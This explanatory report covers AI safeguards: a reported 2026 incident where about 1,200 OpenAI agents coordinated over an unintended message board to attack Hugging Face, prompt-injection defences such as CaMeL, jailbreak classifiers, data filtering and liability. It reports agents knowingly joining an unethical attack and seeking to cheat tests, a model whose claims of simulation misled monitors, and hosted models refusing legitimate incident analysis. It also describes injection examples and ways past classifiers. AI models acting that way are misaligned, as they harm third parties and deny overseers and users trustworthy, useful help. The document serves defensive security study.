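Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, studied what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, though OpenAI could redact what they wrote. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in quickly.

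One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, 9 had taken on work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

This resembles prompt injection, but nobody planted the messages to trick the agents, and most of those that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary assistant would react to a stranger's instructions on a web page. FAR.AI's tests don't show this either, because FAR.AI sent every attack as a user's message and ran no agents.

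OpenAI says it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that this training didn't cover the situation the board put them in. It now plans to train agents to resist influence from unverified channels. This training may help, but a model still has to judge which text to trust, and a single gap in training doesn't fully explain why that is so hard.

Text can also mislead a safeguard. Anthropic ran some of its new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for sabotage or reckless behaviour, on records of its own incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the four, because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated that as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

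### Refusing the defenders

The filters were absent from the system that launched the attack, but they hindered the people investigating it. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading hosted models. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

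Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had made Fable 5's classifier stricter about two weeks earlier, after Amazon's researchers got past it. The change may have increased refusals, but no evidence shows that it did, and Opus refused too.

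The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log were sent outside the company. Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it, and guessed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one with no restrictions. In fact, the attack came from a model-hosting company's own models, running with their filters off.

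Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it passed its complaint on to the companies. Vetted access of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic offer for security work could avoid the problem, but a company needs to have it before the attack begins. Hugging Face instead advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. If they follow this advice, the safeguards will have moved some honest work to open-weight models as well.

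## Separating commands from data

The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators had to estimate the sender's intent from the text. Some designs avoid this by letting outsiders submit any text but preventing the system from treating it as a command. Telephone companies did this when they moved control signals off the voice line, and programmers have since done it for databases and computer memory. The separation is harder with language models, which take in commands and data as one stream of text, but researchers have found ways to enforce it outside the model.

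### A command with a blank in it

Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's account balance by name. Many sites keep such records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds the command by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Maria'
```

Now someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name:

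```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", every customer meets the condition, and the database returns all their balances. Programmers call this SQL injection.

Rejecting quotation marks blocks legitimate names such as O'Brien and doesn't protect fields that hold numbers, where an attacker may not need a quotation mark. In 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that cleaning inputs in this way is brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*.

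A parameterised query avoids the problem. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives this example:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program sends the command with a question mark in place of the name, so the database can interpret the command without anything the customer typed. The program supplies the name separately, and the database uses it only as a value to search for. Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` gets no results, because no customer has that name.

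This method needs no list of bad inputs, because the database never treats text in the blank as a command. An attack nobody has thought of yet fails for the same reason as a familiar one.

A few parts of a query, such as the name of a table, can't be blanks, so programmers have to check those another way. The method also works only where programmers use it. In 2023, criminals used SQL injection to steal data through a file-transfer program. Its maker patched three critical flaws in about two weeks, but the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to an estimate cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). In its *Secure by Design Alert*, CISA complained that manufacturers were still making products with this defect after two decades of warnings.

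SQL injection on websites peaked around 2010 and is now rare, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He credits better defaults and approaches, which came only after a decade of break-ins.

### Memory-safe languages

Programs can also treat data as commands inside the computer's memory. Suppose a program written in the language C sets aside room for 8 characters, and a user sends 12. C doesn't check the length, so the last 4 characters can overwrite whatever follows in memory. If the overwritten information determines what the program does next, an attacker who chooses the characters carefully can sometimes take over the computer.

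These flaws make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, according to figures that Williams-King and colleagues cite. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Python largely prevent them. Python checks each memory access as the program runs, while Rust does much of the checking beforehand.

Android, Google's phone operating system, has some of the best figures on what this achieves. It had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number later fell below 50. Memory-safety vulnerabilities dropped from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over six years. In 2025 their share fell below 20% for the first time, Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android*.

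Google concentrated on new code and did not have to rewrite the whole system. By 2025, its Android developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++. If flaws in old code gradually run out, as Ozment's study of OpenBSD suggested, the total number of flaws falls once new code stops adding more.

Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One case is a weak basis for a rate, but even the usual 95% upper limit for one observed case, about 5.6, would give only 1.1 per million lines. The gap may narrow somewhat as people spend more time searching the Rust code.

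The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Programmers use it for jobs such as controlling hardware, where the language's normal rules are too strict, and they have to mark these sections, so reviewers know where to look. Android's memory allocator, a separate layer of protection, would have stopped anyone from exploiting the flaw.

Google had reasons besides security to adopt Rust, as the Bell System did with its safer signalling. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google reversed the medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

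### Why language models are different

In May 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that language models, like the old telephone network, are vulnerable because they mix commands with data. He points out that AT&T could change its control tones or try to keep them secret, but could not stop callers from using them for fraud while calls and control signals shared a channel. He sees SQL injection, memory attacks and, most recently, prompt injection as examples of the same problem.

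One of his examples is an assistant that handles someone's email. A stranger sends a message telling it to forward the most interesting recent emails and then delete them, and the assistant obeys. Developers can block a specific message once they know about it, but attackers have endless ways to write another.

Schneier thinks the telephone network's cure isn't available here, because a language model is useful precisely because what it reads changes what it does. A customer who pastes in a style guide wants the model to follow it. He therefore expected piecemeal defences and suggested using narrower systems where possible, such as a program that only reads number plates. (He also writes that models "self-modify" based on their input. A model's parameters normally stay the same while it reads a prompt. Its behaviour changes, and his argument needs no more than that.)

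David C agrees that the model can't separate commands from data, but thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database distinguishes the instructions it carries out from the data it stores or searches for. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can try to add the distinction by marking some of the text as data or training the model to give it less weight, as OpenAI did with its ranking of instructions. But the model doesn't inherently make this distinction, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

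He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he advises them to assume that some attacks on a language model will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software. He likes the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading, so a model that reads mail from strangers should have no powerful tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

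Schneier and the NCSC disagree mainly about whether the SQL comparison helps. Both positions are compatible with the approach researchers have since developed, which accepts that the model may confuse commands with data and designs the surrounding software so that such confusion matters less.

### A plan that strangers can't change

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using one model that plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design and presented CaMeL, a system that closes it.

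Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there. It hasn't seen the email and never will.
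2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email, so it remains untrusted.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter applies a rule about recipients. It allows an address that the user already trusts, and asks the user to approve any other.

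If a stranger wrote that last email and hid an instruction in it to forward the user's whole mailbox, the mailbox would not be forwarded. The only model that reads the instruction can't send mail, and the program has no step that forwards anything. Like the customer's name in a parameterised query, the email fills a blank in a command that was already written.

The stranger can still try to make the second model return the wrong address. In the two-model design, the assistant would then have sent the message there. In CaMeL, the rule in step 5 catches the wrong address unless it is already on the trusted list.

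Schneier had written that a researcher would someday work out how to separate commands from data. Within a year, Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". CaMeL is a retrofit because it leaves the language models unchanged, but it does change how commands enter the system.

### Security and lost work

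AgentDojo, a common test of such systems, gives an agent simulated tasks in areas like banking and travel, and plants injections in the material the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports that 31% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running on an older OpenAI model.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its data rules switched off and then on. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which enforces similar rules in a different way. The agents tried each of 16 tasks three times without an attack:

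| Model and system | Tasks completed, out of 48 tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, CaMeL without data rules | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, CaMeL with data rules | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| GPT-5.2, Randori | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without data rules | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL with data rules | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| MiMo-v2.5, Randori | 31 | 0 of 432 |

The fixed plan stopped most of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. The data rules stopped the few attacks that remained, but they nearly halved the number of completed tasks. These completion rates are rough because they come from only 16 tasks.

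Randori avoids most of that loss, partly by letting the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before any outside text can influence it. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, which is impossible if nothing from the file can affect a payment. Using MiMo-v2.5, Randori succeeded in 31 of the 48 tries with these approvals and in 26 without them, still well above CaMeL's 18. But the approvals also caused Randori's two security failures. In both, the agent had to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced, and rules about where data comes from can't be used to distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same file.

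Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. If the rules require the user's approval too often, the user may start approving everything without looking. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that even he has trouble with such policies.

With newer models, this trade-off may no longer be worthwhile. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. Without CaMeL, 36% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition cited in the paper, where people could adapt their attacks, every leading model tested failed at least some of the time. A fixed plan doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

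The loss in task completion also seems to shrink as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures occurred because the planner has to write its program before it reads any data. If the first search shows that the job needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add one, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

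This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since almost anything might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write much longer programs that cover many possibilities in advance, with an average of about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

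Some designs give up more flexibility for more safety. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six, the simplest of which lets the model choose from predefined actions but never shows it the results. The agent is then immune to injections in those results, but it can't do anything that depends on them. SecureClaw is more permissive and gives its planner a reference number and a short summary for each protected document. The summary can contain some of the original text, so the separation is less strict than in CaMeL. Ma and Schmid report that 0.64% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and that it completed 61% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70% for the unprotected agent.

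### Gaps in the separation

CaMeL's planning model treats everything from its user as trusted, which becomes a problem when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to search a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate the others. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie.

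The first two agents to handle the planted text treated it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which took the whole request as a command from its user. It messaged Julie and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The system was insecure even though each agent was secure by itself. Telephone carriers had a similar problem with SS7, which kept callers off the control channel but trusted messages from other carriers.

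The fix gave agents two channels for talking to each other, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter kept anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across the five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. With the separate channels added, none of 4,745 attacks succeeded. This addition lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

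So even a design that closes a whole class of attacks can miss a new entry point. But the gap needed only one general repair, which covers every message a coordinator passes to the agents under it. It doesn't yet cover agents that talk as equals or share a memory, like those on OpenAI's accidental message board.

CaMeL's tags have gaps too. A program can reveal a secret through the steps it skips as well as those it takes, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL failed to tag the result. They also found that its method of retrying failed plans could leak a secret a little at a time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that splitting the models prevents an injection from adding any tool call, but it also finds that tags are insufficient for some plans if they follow only the data and not the program's choices. That analysis did not cover CaMeL's stricter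 mode, which is meant to handle such choices.

Garby and colleagues therefore built Randori in a new programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it limits leaks. Roughly, changing a secret can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The corresponding guarantee about untrusted data doesn't cover data the planner approved in advance, as in the bill example.

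Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the plan before it runs. It translates the planner's program into a simplified model of every path the program could take, then tests that model against the rules. One example rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and sends the planner an example of what would go wrong, so that the planner can write a better plan. Because the model is simplified, CaMeLoT can also reject some safe plans.

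### What separation leaves open

**A user can give the harmful command.** CaMeL and its successors treat the user's request as trusted because they are designed to carry it out without interference. If a user asks for help attacking a company, the request goes directly to the planning model, and separating commands from data does not make that model refuse. The separation is even less relevant when someone asks how to make a poison, since the answer needs no tools. FAR.AI tested jailbreaks of this kind, and developers still need refusals, filters and account checks to stop them.

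An honest user can also introduce a hostile command by pasting web page text into the request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that a fixed plan doesn't prevent injections in the user's own prompt.

**False information can do harm without adding a command.** David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in one telling the model to approve it. CaMeL could stop that text from triggering an email or opening another file. But the second model still has to read the CV and score it. The hidden text may raise that score and get the wrong person an interview, even though the plan runs as written. Foerster and colleagues show that a misleading advertisement on a computer screen can similarly make an agent take a harmful path already in its plan. They tried comparing several sources of information about the screen,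 but such checks are probabilistic and lack the guarantee that protects the plan.

**The planner itself can choose a harmful method.** In the break-ins of summer 2026, the models attacked real systems while pursuing the tasks they had been given, without needing a harmful command from an outsider. Keeping untrusted text away from a planner doesn't prevent this. The rules on its tools may still help. Garby and colleagues point out that a plan with no advance approvals has no authority beyond what those tools allow, even if an attacker controls the model that wrote it. That holds only if the developer has labelled the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

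## Checks that every route must pass

The other design practice that closes whole classes of abuse is to put the check at a point that every route has to pass. A rule attached to a tool, for example, applies no matter who wrote the plan that uses the tool. The payment cut-offs against spammers' shops and the disabled keypads at the bus terminal both worked this way.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is an early and influential account of the practice. It lists eight design principles, two of which matter most here.

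Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone's permissions may have changed since.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls default deny "fail-safe defaults" and recommends it because mistakes are easier to notice. If a list of permitted actions has a gap, the system refuses something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions allows something it shouldn't, and in normal use nobody may notice.

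AI developers have trouble with parts of complete mediation. A language model has no foolproof way to identify whose instruction it is reading, so the check has to sit outside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran hacking tests with their public filters off, which is the kind of maintenance exception that the principle rules out.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Default deny is easiest to apply to an agent's actions, because ordinary software can compare each one with a list. Suppose a company builds an assistant that books travel:

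| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar | Allow |
| Search for flights | Allow |
| Buy a ticket for up to £300 in the user's name | Allow |
| Buy a more expensive ticket | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The last row matters most because it blocks any action the table doesn't list. If the company later gives the assistant a tool for sending mail, the assistant can't use it until somebody adds a row. The rules also apply whether a request is typed by the user, hidden on a web page or sent by another agent, so they already cover a new entry point of this kind when it opens. With a list of forbidden actions instead, the assistant could use the mail tool until someone forbade it.

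Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege", each program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong.

Permitted actions can still cause harm. The assistant could buy a £250 ticket to the wrong city, for example. A permitted action can also lead to a forbidden one, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal software store. Someone has to work out what the permissions allow in combination, which gets harder as the list grows.

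### Screening answers

Nobody could list every harmless answer a chatbot might give, so developers can't apply default deny to answers in the same way. They use classifiers instead. Anthropic runs them on every user request to its Fable models.

Within a few subjects, these classifiers come fairly close to default deny. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". In cybersecurity, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. One advantage of the margin is that a minor jailbreak may give an attacker only the answers to requests within it, which are not dangerous. Outside these subjects, the default is still to allow.

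The best figures on the cost of such screening come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Testers got past it with exchanges in which each half looked harmless without the other. The newer system reads the two together:

1. A "probe", which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores the exchange while the model is still writing. It reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing.
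2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange. In a month of real traffic, this happened for about 5.5% of it.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving them roughly equal weight, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

Anthropic paid testers to attack this system and three others. A successful attack counted as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

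| System | Attempts | Serious successes | Computing cost, compared with the earlier system | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

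The cost column compares classifiers with each other, not with the model they protect. Anthropic's first published version, from 2025, added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real queries. If the earlier system in the table added about as much, the newest one adds less than 1%. The newest system refuses 0.05% of queries, and the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower because some of those queries may have been harmful.

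The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. One success in 198,000 attempts is 0.005 per thousand, against 0.019 for the earlier system, but with only one case, the true rate could be as high as 0.028. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the paid programme also found none that fully defeated the third system in the table, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

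Methods that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions. It normally scored 74%, but its score fell to 49% and 32% under two of the methods that had worked against the earlier classifiers. Timm and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss as protection, citing newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

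### Leaving the knowledge out

A classifier can't protect a model that somebody has downloaded and runs without it. But the developer can act earlier, by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data. Because every copy of the model comes from the same training, each one then starts out without knowledge of that subject, wherever people run it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They didn't try to measure knowledge of real weapons. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics as a stand-in, and filtered the training data in two stages:

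1. A program looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents did not, and stayed in.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the list had caught, about 8% of the total. This is closer to default deny, but it also removes a good deal of ordinary biology.

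They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on the stand-in questions and no worse on unrelated ones. They still lacked the missing knowledge after the researchers tried to restore it with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

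A model trained on data from which dangerous information was removed can still use that information if it is supplied later, for example through a web search. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text helped, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents.

Filtering whole documents also removes harmless passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. This takes little compute, works even when some of the labels guiding it are wrong, and became more effective as the models grew. The largest models tested had only about 7 billion parameters, however, and the trend could reverse. A much larger model might work out a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied by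 a user.

Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They also point out that removing a capability can remove something customers want. A developer can probably sell a model with little knowledge of virology, but the skills that make a model good at programming also help it attack software.

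### Adding up the layers

None of these checks is reliable enough alone, so developers combine them. This helps less when the checks fail on the same attacks.

Suppose a system has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 4% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, and that each layer still misses 10% overall. Each one then misses another 6% of all attacks, which is 6.25% of the remaining 96%. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets through is

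0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³ ≈ 0.0402, or about 4%

That is 40 times as many as before, although tests of each layer by itself would give exactly the same results. The shared weakness also determines whether a fourth layer is worth buying:

| Layers, each missing 10% of attacks | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a shared weakness | 4.02% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 4.00% |
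| The same three, plus an independent fourth | 0.40% |

Adding a different kind of check helps a developer more than adding another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this in their own system. Their two separate classifiers tended to flag the same jailbreak attempts as harmful, and combining them helped only a little. A probe, which uses the model's internal activity rather than its text, matched the larger classifier less closely, and the pair did substantially better than either alone. Timm and colleagues similarly recommend screening a model's input, reasoning and output, and using both text and internal signals.

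Even if each attack is unlikely to succeed, an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 63%. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that prompt injections succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries, which corresponds to roughly 7% per try if the tries were independent. Layered safeguards therefore work best combined with a limit on retries, such as suspending an account after repeated alarms.

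### Where a common check fails

Even if a company checks every route into its own service, a determined person can sometimes avoid the check by running a downloaded model or using another supplier's service.

People can also split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. A filter that reads the request and answer together can catch this within a single exchange. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the whole conversation, since harmful intent may emerge only over several turns. Anthropic keeps records for 30 days, so its staff can also look across conversations. But no supplier can see the pieces that someone sends to its competitors, and keeping more records reduces users' privacy. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some independent testers withheld their confidential test questions from Fable 5 because of the new retention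 policy.

The last problem is that the check also blocks harmless requests, which gives operators a reason to loosen it. Harmful requests are so rare that most blocked requests come from honest users. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. For every 100,000 requests, it blocks about 50 harmless ones and one harmful one. At the 0.38% refusal rate of the 2025 system, it would block about 380 harmless ones. Nearly all the customers who complain are therefore right, and operators see little evidence of the attacks the classifier prevents.

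A low refusal rate is also easier to achieve when classifiers have a narrow target. The 0.05% figure is for classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 were much broader at launch. Independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

Two months later, the company relaxed the biology check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People could now ask about lab results and symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic says it started with a broad check because waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks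 or months.

This looks like a sensible way to loosen a check. The company started by refusing requests, learned from those refusals which requests were harmless, and then allowed them. It said it had verified that the new version would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research, which is vaguer than the 85% figure. An operator under more commercial pressure could loosen a check in the same way without testing what the narrower version misses.

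The method also depends on users noticing when they have been refused, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument assumes. A hidden refusal removes the main advantage of default deny, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard on requests about developing advanced AI models. After researchers complained, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

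### A floor for every supplier

Good checks do little to protect the public if attackers can choose a supplier without them. FAR.AI responded to this problem in July 2026 with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of certain common jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

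FAR.AI deliberately set a low standard. Timm and colleagues write that deciding how much protection is enough is complicated, but that it is much easier to say a developer should use defences that several competitors already run. A model may meet this standard and still be insecure, but failing it means the model is vulnerable to attacks that other companies have shown how to stop.

The reason for a common floor is displacement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, until they succeed, settle for something less serious or attract enough attention to get caught. If attackers know which model is weakest, the cost of misuse is the lowest price among all the suppliers. For the two models that resisted every jailbreak in its tests, FAR.AI puts the price of finding a universal one at $14,000 or more. Different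 improvements would change the lowest price as follows:

| Change | Cheapest model to break |
|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| The two strongest models become ten times harder to break | $58 |
| Grok improves to Gemini's level | $278 |
| Grok and Gemini both reach the level of the other two | At least $14,000 |

More work on the strongest models would not change the lowest price. This applies only to attackers who shop around, and not all of them will. Some booter operators, for example, gave up after the FBI seized their sites. The lowest price also doesn't account for adaptive attacks or the other ways into an agent.

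Open-weight models limit what a minimum standard for hosted services can achieve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are less than a year behind the leading closed models. Even if every hosted service met the standard, an attacker could download a slightly older model and remove its refusals. The standard would then guard mainly against misuse of abilities that only the newest hosted models have, unless developers of open-weight models also filter their training data.

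FAR.AI's ranking may also slightly favor Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic had some chance to fix the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI's testers look for. That hardly explains a difference between $58 and $14,000, and OpenAI's model did equally well. Other developers might also improve their safeguards by inviting the same testers.

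A standard also needs a way to decide how much a particular failure matters. Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun to draft one with four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond what they could do with other tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
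- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

The method that Amazon's researchers reported in June would have scored low on the first question, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

### Who pays when a safeguard fails

FAR.AI can publish a ranking, but it can't make anyone improve. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most measures for managing AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some of them into law. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only from suppliers that meet the standard. Anthropic wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all developers of leading models. It would gain from this because it has already paid for expensive safeguards and its competitors would have to do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

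These proposals concern what developers must build, and they leave open who should bear the loss when it fails. The card networks' liability shift is a useful model, and the formula for a shop's choice of terminal needs little change. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and prevents harm to outsiders that would cost H a year on average. A developer interested only in its own finances installs it if

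C < s × H

where s is now the developer's share of the cost. With invented figures of $4 million for C and $10 million for H, the safeguard is well worth having for society. A developer that pays for 20% of the harm saves only $2 million and leaves it out. At 50%, the developer saves $5 million and installs it.

The remedy may already exist, as it did with chip terminals, because FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence. A comparable rule could make developers who fall short of the minimum standard pay for harm from attacks that the standard would have stopped, and excuse those who meet it.

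Such a rule would need to put the cost on whoever could have installed the missing check. The model's developer controls the training data and classifiers, while the company that builds a product with the model usually controls what its agent may do. The rule would be harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers can filter the training data, but someone else may later remove the other safeguards, and that person may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

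Liability is weakest for the harms that developers fear most. If an attack does $100 billion of damage and the company responsible has $10 billion, the company can pay at most 10% of the damage, so s can't exceed 10%, whatever the law requires. The company may also not survive to learn from the attack. For such harms, requiring the check before release does more than imposing liability afterwards.

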